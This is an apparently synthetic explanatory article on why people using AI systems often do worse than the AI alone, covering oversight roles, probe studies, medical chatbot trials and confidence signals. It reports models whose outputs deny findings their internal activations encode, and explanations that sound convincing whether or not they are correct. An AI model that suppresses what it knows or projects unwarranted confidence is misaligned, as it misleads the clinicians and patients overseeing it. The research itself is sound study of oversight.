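# Why People Using AI Systems Often Do Worse Than the AI Alone

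## People in AI decision systems and what must reach them

A human in the loop is a person who supplies input to an AI system, interprets its output, or approves or changes that output before it takes effect. Examples include radiologists who read scans with an AI tool, judges who consult a computed risk score, and programmers who approve the steps of a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). The usual argument for this arrangement is that a person will catch the system's errors and add what it lacks. In experiments, however, people who use an AI system often do better than people without one but worse than the system alone. One explanation is that the system has information, either an answer or a sign that its answer is wrong, that never affects the person's decision.

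*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human gives feedback from which a model learns. Someone using an AI agent at work may now stop a mistake, authorise an action and leave a record that a developer can use for training, all with one click on "approve".

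### Advice, approval and monitoring

An emergency doctor has a patient's chest X-ray and a model that can answer questions about it. She wants to know whether the patient has a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill within hours if untreated. The hospital could connect her to the model in three ways. Under advice, she asks the model, reads its answer and makes the diagnosis herself. Under approval, the model drafts the report and the software holds it back until she signs. Under monitoring, the model reads each X-ray as it arrives and moves urgent patients up the queue, while she watches the queue and steps in if something looks wrong.

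Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the important distinction is between approval and monitoring. They call a person whose contribution the process requires a "gate", and a person who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself a "switch". They reserve "human in the loop" for the gate and call the switch a "human on the loop", though many writers use "human in the loop" for both. An influential scale of automation levels from 2000 places the two next to each other without marking this distinction. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If a doctor is out of the room when that time runs out, her report is sent at level 6, whereas at level 5 it waits for her approval.

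Requiring a person's approval does not ensure that the person checks anything. If the doctor signs every draft unread, she is still in the loop on Baum and Laux's definition, because no report leaves without her signature, but she protects nobody. They therefore think a well-prepared monitor may do more good than a routine signer. But monitors can also miss errors. When the model wrongly answers "no", no alarm draws the doctor's attention to the film, and people tend to miss what an automated system does not flag (one half of what psychologists call automation bias).

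### What it means for a model to know something

Philosophers usually treat knowledge as a kind of belief. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) describes researchers' use of the word for language models as somewhat haphazard, and reports a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions. This section uses a minimal, practical definition that doesn't depend on whether neural networks have beliefs. A model knows an answer if it gives that answer when it receives the full case, or if researchers can read the information from its internal activations.

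A single reply is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the model may have guessed, or it may fail when the same question is worded differently. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines knowledge by ranking. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, such as Paris with London for the capital of France. A scoring function, which is any rule that uses the model to rate how likely an answer is to be correct, then rates both answers. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score, so eight pairs out of ten give 0.8. The function may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which an outside observer can see, or it may use the model's intermediate computation. If a score that uses the intermediate computation ranks answers better than any score based only on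 what an outside observer can see, the model has what *Inside-Out* calls hidden knowledge.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. These numbers, called activations, make up the intermediate computation. People can't read them directly, so researchers train a probe, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes as a small classifier that works on the frozen activations of a larger model and leaves that model unchanged. For example, researchers could train a probe on the activations for a few hundred X-rays with and without a pneumothorax, then test whether it can classify new X-rays.

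Gekhman and colleagues ran their test on three open models of seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), using about 1,700 factual questions. The probe ranked answers better than any outside score, with a relative advantage that averaged 40 percent and ranged from 14 percent for one model to 57 percent for another. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

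The doctor's X-ray model also resembles real ones. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models that take an image and a question and reply in text. On 432 films with a pneumothorax and 432 without, two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" every time. Two others, Lingshu and MedGemma, found 67 and 38 percent of the cases on the same films. A probe could still detect the pneumothorax from the activations of the two models that had reported none. Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weaker internal representation and partly to suppression at the output. These are small models, but size doesn't fully explain the failure, since a version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger still found only 4 percent of the cases.

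Probe results need careful interpretation. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a medical hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 percent. A probe on its activations did far better, giving the hazardous case the higher score in about 98 of 100 random pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case. But a physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the physician's writing from the patients' would score about 83 on the same measure, so some of the probe's success may come from detecting writing style. The 45 percent figure is also uncertain, because it relies on a list of keywords to identify which replies were warnings.

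A probe with access to the ingredients of an answer might also learn to compute the answer itself, rather than detect it in the model's activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this possibility for sums and does not fully exclude it. To address this problem, researchers restrict probes to very simple functions and, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, alter the activations to see whether the output changes. When Basu and colleagues did so, their best method corrected 24 percent of the missed hazards and spoiled 6 percent of the correct warnings. A good probe therefore shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not whether the model uses it. A doctor who sees only the reply gets no benefit from that information.

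### Five points that knowledge must pass

Between the model and the treatment of the patient there are five points at which the right answer can drop out.

1. The person supplies the facts. The doctor has to submit the right film, ask about the right finding, and mention whatever else bears on it, such as a fall that morning.
2. The model states the answer. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL fail here, since their activations carry a trace of the pneumothorax and their text denies it.
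3. The person understands the answer. A reply that mentions a pleural line helps only a reader who knows that this line marks the edge of a collapsed lung.
4. The person gives the answer weight. The doctor may have formed an impression of the film already and prefer it to a correct reply.
5. The person acts on it. She may accept the diagnosis and still not order the treatment, because her shift ends or because the decision belongs to someone else.

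An answer has to get through all five points. If 95 percent of the correct answers that reach each point get through it, only 77 percent make it to the end, even if nobody is especially careless.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of AI systems in research, describes several of these failures: people reject a correct recommendation because they do not understand it, accept a wrong one because the system seems authoritative, or misunderstand how confident the system is. Giving the model's advice more weight is therefore not always better. The doctor needs to trust the model according to how reliable it is on the case at hand, which researchers call trust calibration. The remedy also depends on where the loss occurs. Teaching the doctor to read replies more closely, for example, will not reveal a pneumothorax that the model never reports.

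The points also change with the arrangement. Under monitoring, the doctor may supply no facts at all, because the model receives the films automatically, and the model gives its answer by moving a patient up the queue or leaving the patient in place. Under approval, the doctor's only action is to sign or refuse to sign.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system gets the right result. Reliability is the ability to give acceptable results over repeated use, and a system can be high in one and low in the other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts: consistency (the same task gives the same result on repeated runs), robustness (small changes in conditions do little damage), predictability (the system's confidence indicates when it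 is likely to fail) and safety (failures stay within bounds).

Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each faces ten kinds of case and gets 90 percent right overall. System A is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth, while System B is right nine times in ten on every kind. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. System A scores 1 and System B scores 0.64. A doctor who knows which kind of case System A gets wrong can handle those patients herself, but with System B she can't tell which answers to check. If nobody has told her about the tenth kind, System A will miss every such patient and still score 1 for consistency. This is the situation with Qwen2.5-VL and the collapsed lung, so consistency alone does not make a system reliable.

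Average accuracy can hide a model's weakness on a particular finding. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy of the five models that Kale and Bajwa first compared, at 70 percent over seven findings, against 62 percent for Lingshu. A hospital that chose by that figure would get the model that misses more pneumothoraces. In a ward where one film in a hundred shows a pneumothorax, a model that always answers "no" is 99 percent accurate on that finding, even though it misses every case. Across 15 models released over two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

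### Augmentation and synergy

The same measures apply to a doctor, a model, and the two together, so experiments on the subject compare the model without a person (AI alone), the person without the model (human alone), and the person using the model (combined). In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when the combined condition beats the human alone, and synergy when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

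Suppose a model alone diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly, a doctor alone 70 percent, and the doctor with the model 80 percent. This is augmentation without synergy. The doctor gains ten points by using the model, but the hospital would gain another ten by using the model's answers unchanged. That shortfall is a net figure, so the doctor may still have contributed something the model lacked. Over 100 cases, for example, she might have corrected 5 of the model's 10 errors but rejected 15 of its 90 correct answers, leaving 80 correct.

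Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of earlier experiments, with the same interface and pool of participants, in which people using the AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. When classifying bird photographs, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and people with the AI reached 90 percent, which is synergy because the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

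A 2024 diagnostic trial shows why it matters to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with a language model had a median score of 76 percent on written cases, and physicians with conventional resources had 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts. Without that third measurement, the tool would have seemed of little use. Every surviving transcript showed that the physicians given the model had used it. The model is now outdated, but the lesson about method still applies because few studies measure the AI alone. Of the 1,955 results that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected from newer experiments, only 171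 included that measurement. In those 171, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, while the full set shows a gain over people working unaided.

### What a reviewer needs in order to judge

Hospitals and regulators put people in AI decision systems as a safeguard as well as to improve performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It adds that people need both the control to intervene and the understanding to recognise when intervention is necessary.

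A doctor signing a draft report can easily strike out a model's false "no pneumothorax," but the text gives her no reason to. On films that show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, HuatuoGPT-Vision often describes the lung fields as well expanded, in the same fluent and specific language as a correct negative. Kale and Bajwa point out that a clinician cannot tell the two apart from the text. The doctor would have to find the collapsed lung on the film herself, so the safeguard is only as good as her own reading. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that such skills may fade in people who leave the work to a machine. She may also cross out a correctly reported pneumothorax if she cannot see what the model responded to. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Reviewers also need the information behind an output to have good grounds for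 approving or rejecting it.

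## How a correct answer gets lost between a model and its user

Unlike the emergency doctor reading a reply about an X-ray, someone at home with a bad headache usually can't judge whether the model's reply makes sense. That person has to work out what to tell the model as well as what to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy on its own carries over to the decisions people make in this position.

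The part that goes missing is the transfer loss: the cases that a model gets right alone but that people who use it get wrong. It can be larger than the gap between the two accuracy figures. For the doctor who corrected 5 of a model's errors but rejected 15 of its correct answers, the gap is 10 cases and the transfer loss is 15. In general,

transfer loss = P(model right, user wrong) ≥ P(model right) − P(user right)

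The two sides are equal only if the user is never right where the model alone is wrong. Experiments usually report the two accuracies on the right-hand side, which give a minimum for the loss.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that could arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, which is a sign of bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so a reader had to pick out what mattered. The three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each case, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and Bean and colleagues combined their lists.

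Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient. They were randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it replies) or no model. The control group, which got no model, could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named all the conditions they thought relevant. An answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized.

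The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions directly. The table compares these results with the results when people were involved.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Named in conversation with a user | Share left after the conversation | Named in the user's final answer | Share left after the user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
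| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.69 | under 34.5% | under 0.53 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.68 | under 34.5% | under 0.52 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.81 | under 34.5% | under 0.48 |

For GPT-4o, the success rate falls from 94.7% to 65.7% during the conversation, leaving about 69% of the model's original rate. It then falls to at most 34.5% when the user chooses an answer, leaving at most about 53% of the remainder. Over both steps, at most about 36% of the original rate is left. By the formula above, the transfer loss is at least 94.7 − 34.5, or about 60 cases in 100.

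The share left after the user's choice is probably too high, because the calculation credits the model with every relevant condition participants named, including any they may have known themselves and the model never mentioned. Users of Command R+ did not name relevant conditions more often than other users, even though correct suggestions came up most often in their conversations.

The loss is smaller for choosing the level of care. GPT-4o alone chose correctly in 64.7 percent of runs, while every group of users did so in less than 44.2 percent of cases, so the loss for GPT-4o is at least 20 points. Llama 3 alone chose correctly in only 48.8 percent of runs, and the difference from its users could be chance. Scoring explains part of the gap between the 20-point loss here and the 60-point loss for naming conditions. Wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a longer list of conditions was more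 likely to include a right one, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. The level of care allows only one answer, so the 20-point figure is the better guide to what a patient would lose.

The control group was better at naming conditions than the people with a model. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, so if about a third of the people with a model succeeded, a little under half of the control group did. The control group also more often named one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. Most of its members used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. The groups did not differ measurably in choosing the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models therefore produced no augmentation on either measure.

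### Incomplete descriptions, wrong replies and poor selection

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which can point to gallstones. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got answers about stress.

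The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. One reply gave a user in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users could sometimes correct these mistakes. One participant with the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

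It isn't always clear whether the user or the model is to blame. Two participants described the cinema headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the pain came on suddenly, which is the typical sign of this kind of bleeding. The other participant's message was incomplete, though a severe headache with a stiff neck should have been alarming enough without that detail.

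Users who received a correct suggestion often failed to pick it out. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would give about 34 percent, so users' judgement added less than five percentage points. Users also kept only 1.33 conditions on average, and cutting the list that much at random would discard four in ten of the correct suggestions. A GPT-4o user who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 66 percent, nearly double what users actually scored.

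A small experiment suggests that users struggle to select the right suggestion because they can't easily tell better answers from worse ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three commercial models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, whereas the laypeople rated all three favourably and much alike. For ChatGPT, laypeople found the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand. Ten laypeople, most of them young, are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the behaviour of Bean's participants, who had little basis for preferring one suggestion to another.

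People with some medical training can lose far fewer of a model's correct answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, against 32.4 percent for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. Medical students know how to present a case, and they can check a suggested disease against the findings even if they would never have thought of it themselves. The students also had more room to improve than the physicians in the diagnostic trial described earlier.

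### Exam questions and simulated patients as tests

Developers usually test medical models with exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested three models on 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set drawn from medical licensing exams, choosing questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60 percent pass mark. Their scores were almost unrelated to how well people did using the same model on the matching scenario, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20. An exam question contains the relevant facts, already selected and put into medical terms. The model only has to state the answer, which is one of the five points that knowledge must pass to reach a decision.

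A more realistic but still cheap test uses a second language model to simulate the user. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models in plain language. Across 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent, far more often than the human participants did, and chose the right level of care in 57.3 percent.

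Even with scores that are too high, the simulation would be useful if it showed which scenarios cause trouble, but it did so only weakly. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rose point for point with simulated accuracy from one scenario to the next. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, with wide margins of error, and indistinguishable from zero for conditions. The test was also supposed to capture how real people vary in what they notice and leave out, but the simulated patients were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right level of care or none did.

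*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides patients using a set of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. Its top three choices included a suitable flowchart 95 percent of the time, and it followed the chart correctly 99 percent of the time. The flowcharts may well help, since they specify what the system should ask, but all of the conversations were synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would end up with the right care.

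### Acted cases and full descriptions

Bean's participants were not ill but were paid £2.25 to act out written cases. A person in real pain might try harder, or might be too frightened to think clearly. Acting could also have made the task easier, because the written case could include a decisive symptom that a real patient might never have noticed. It is hard to say which effect is larger. But the control group acted out the same scenarios in the same setting and named relevant medical conditions more often, so the acting cannot easily explain why access to a model failed to help.

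Another objection is that the models alone received the complete scenario, while real patients don't start a chat with full case notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a commentary on the use of models to triage patients without a clinician, raises the same objection to other strong results, because even the "limited information" that models received at the first assessment came from physicians' notes. A chatbot therefore should not be expected to match GPT-4o's 94.7 percent with real patients. Missing information explains some of the drop from 94.7 to 65.7 percent, though the participants had the full text and could have passed on all of it. It does not explain the further drop to under 34.5 percent, because in those cases the model had already named the condition.

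Everyday wording does not in itself make models less accurate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared five newer models on the same cases in two formats. The models were right 63.6 percent of the time when the prompt looked like an exam question and 70.1 percent when it looked like a patient's message. A message's content seems to matter more than its style. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions. When a message mentioned that family or friends had played the symptoms down, the advice in borderline cases shifted sharply, mostly towards less urgent care.

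The age of the models is a more serious limitation. All three date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical knowledge but leave open whether users would benefit. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the whole case, so better medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most five percentage points. Any further improvement would have to come from getting more information out of the user or making the answer easier to recognise.

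### Models that ask questions first

Doctors ask for the facts they need instead of waiting for patients to volunteer them. Hua and colleagues describe a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. They tested whether current models also ask patients for the right facts. In July 2026 they sent three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the kind of message a patient might type, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Over the next few messages it emerged that this patient had diabetes, had skipped an insulin injection and was breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

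There were four such cases and three models, so each condition of the test had 12 conversations. In 9 of the 12, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered a single question. Most of the first replies contained questions, but in the same message as the advice, and someone who feels sick may stop reading once the advice sounds reassuring. The models could recognise danger once somebody described it. All three responded to an opening message of "chest hurt" with warnings and questions, and the models objected in 8 of 9 cases when a patient announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms.

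Hua and colleagues then added an instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. The number of conversations that began with home care fell from 9 to 0, but the models still missed important questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines, up from none without the instruction. The sample is tiny, with each case run once per model, and the patients were either fixed scripts or simulated users, which Bean's results give reason to distrust. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric consultations, the best of 12 models also scored lower than human experts for professional interviewing (3.72 versus 4.25), although the models did better at expressing empathy and choosing treatment.

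In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google had people bring their own health questions to a model trained to ask for missing context. The model, called Wayfinding AI, was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main experiment, 130 people used both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model without knowing which was which. In the conversations that participants shared, 90 percent of the ordinary model's first replies contained no question, compared with 4 percent of Wayfinding AI's. Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference when asked which of the two they would choose next time.

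In an earlier round of the same research, the model placed its clarifying questions at the end or in the middle of long replies, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues therefore moved the model's current best answer into a separate column and left only the questions in the chat, after which people did answer them. The layout and the training changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The experiment also measured satisfaction, not whether people reached correct conclusions. This matters because, as Sayres and colleagues note, other researchers found that telling a model to ask clarifying questions made its performance worse.

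### Novices with language models in biology

Two biology trials compared people working with and without language models from 2025, to test whether the models help untrained people do work that could be misused. The trials are also relevant to transfer loss, because models score very well on written biology tests.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues had novices work at a computer on eight sets of difficult problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between problems with and without language models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without the models. Those with access could use several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. Everyone could search the internet.

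Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. On three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. This is clear augmentation, which Bean did not find. The conditions were also more favorable to users, who had the question as a document, plenty of time and several models to compare.

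There was still a transfer loss on most of the problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had the figures, with the best model alone doing better than novices using models. On one set, the models alone scored 0.49 and the novices using them scored 0.25, below the experts' 0.33. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. This is weak evidence that the novices contributed something, because a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

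The novices could give the model the entire question, so incomplete input can explain little of the loss. They more likely went wrong when choosing which answer to accept. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who reported complete confidence were right only about 45 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and suspect that many participants relied on the models too little.

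*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five practical tasks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

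Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. This result does not show that the models were useless, because with so few successes the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is below the ratio of about 3.4 that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

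The laboratory trial could not test the AI alone, because a language model cannot handle a pipette, so nobody can calculate the transfer loss. The trial does show an obstacle that written tests leave out, because novices had to carry out the model's answer by hand instead of submitting it as it stood. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn manual technique better by watching than by reading. The models also made errors, and novices may not have known enough to notice them or to ask a better question. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

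## What a model signals about its own errors and what readers believe

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology experiment and the doctor with the X-ray could not easily tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Probabilities computed by the model could help them. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write, and answers with low probabilities are more often wrong, but users normally see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information readers get from the text alone.

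### Confidence from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer begins. Suppose these are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens that aren't answers. Dividing each by their sum of 0.80 gives 0.125, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.125. The model's answer is C, and its confidence is 0.50.

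An open question has no fixed list of options, so Steyvers and colleagues added a step after the model answered. They gave it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They calculated its confidence as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Other researchers ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

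### Calibration error and AUC

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70 percent of the answers with 70 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into bins *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

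ECE = Σ (answers in *Bₘ* / *N*) × |average confidence in *Bₘ* − accuracy in *Bₘ*|

A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

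Basu and colleagues' probe for medical hazards had an AUC of about 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers five questions, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for its three right answers and 0.7 and 0.5 for its two wrong ones. With two bins divided at 0.75, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1, a difference of 0.15. The lower bin has an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of one third, a difference of 0.27. The ECE is 2/5 × 0.15 + 3/5 × 0.27, or 0.22. There are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right one has higher confidence in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

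AUC matters more than ECE for finding errors. A reader who gives all five answers a 60 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, because three of the five are right, but can't tell which answers to check. This reader's AUC is 0.5 if ties count as half. Subtracting 0.4 from each of the model's scores raises the ECE to 0.30 but leaves the AUC at 0.83.

Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference between the model's calibration and its readers' calibration, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in how well the model and its readers separate right answers from wrong ones.

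### What 301 readers made of the explanations

The experiments used three models that are now outdated. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and gpt-4o-mini, a small version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. Each of the 301 participants, all living in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations.

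| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default text | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default text | AUC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.689 |

With the default text, readers would rank about 59 or 60 of 100 pairs correctly, while ranking by the models' own confidence would get 75 to 78 right. Readers of gpt-4o-mini were almost as well calibrated as the model, but they were no better than the other groups of readers at telling right answers from wrong ones.

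Part of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. As a result, gpt-4o-mini got 63 percent right, compared with 85 percent in a larger sample, and readers who expected its usual performance would have overrated it. But the selection hardly changed PaLM2's accuracy (50 percent versus 51), and its readers had the largest calibration error. The selection also doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

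The instructions probably contributed, because they told each model which answer it had given and asked for an explanation without prompting it to express doubt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. They also suspect that training on human preferences rewards detailed, convincing explanations, because people like them.

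In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, readers were more confident in the answer when the wording was more certain. The last column under each measure in the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, explanations said "not sure" when the model's confidence was up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. Matching the wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM2 and half for gpt-4o-mini.

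Steyvers and colleagues simulated the condition with matched explanations by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit, so no group of participants received only matched explanations. They also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for readers of GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for the default text.

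### Longer answers are more believable

The second experiment also varied length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Across the three models, readers had the most confidence in long explanations and the least in bare statements. The extra text did not help them find errors. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that chance could easily produce.

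The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes both explicit markers of confidence, such as "I'm not sure", and implicit ones, such as added detail. Length seems to work as an implicit marker, so a long reply that opens with "I'm not sure" gives readers conflicting signals about how confident to be. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations also raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone did.

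### When showing confidence would help

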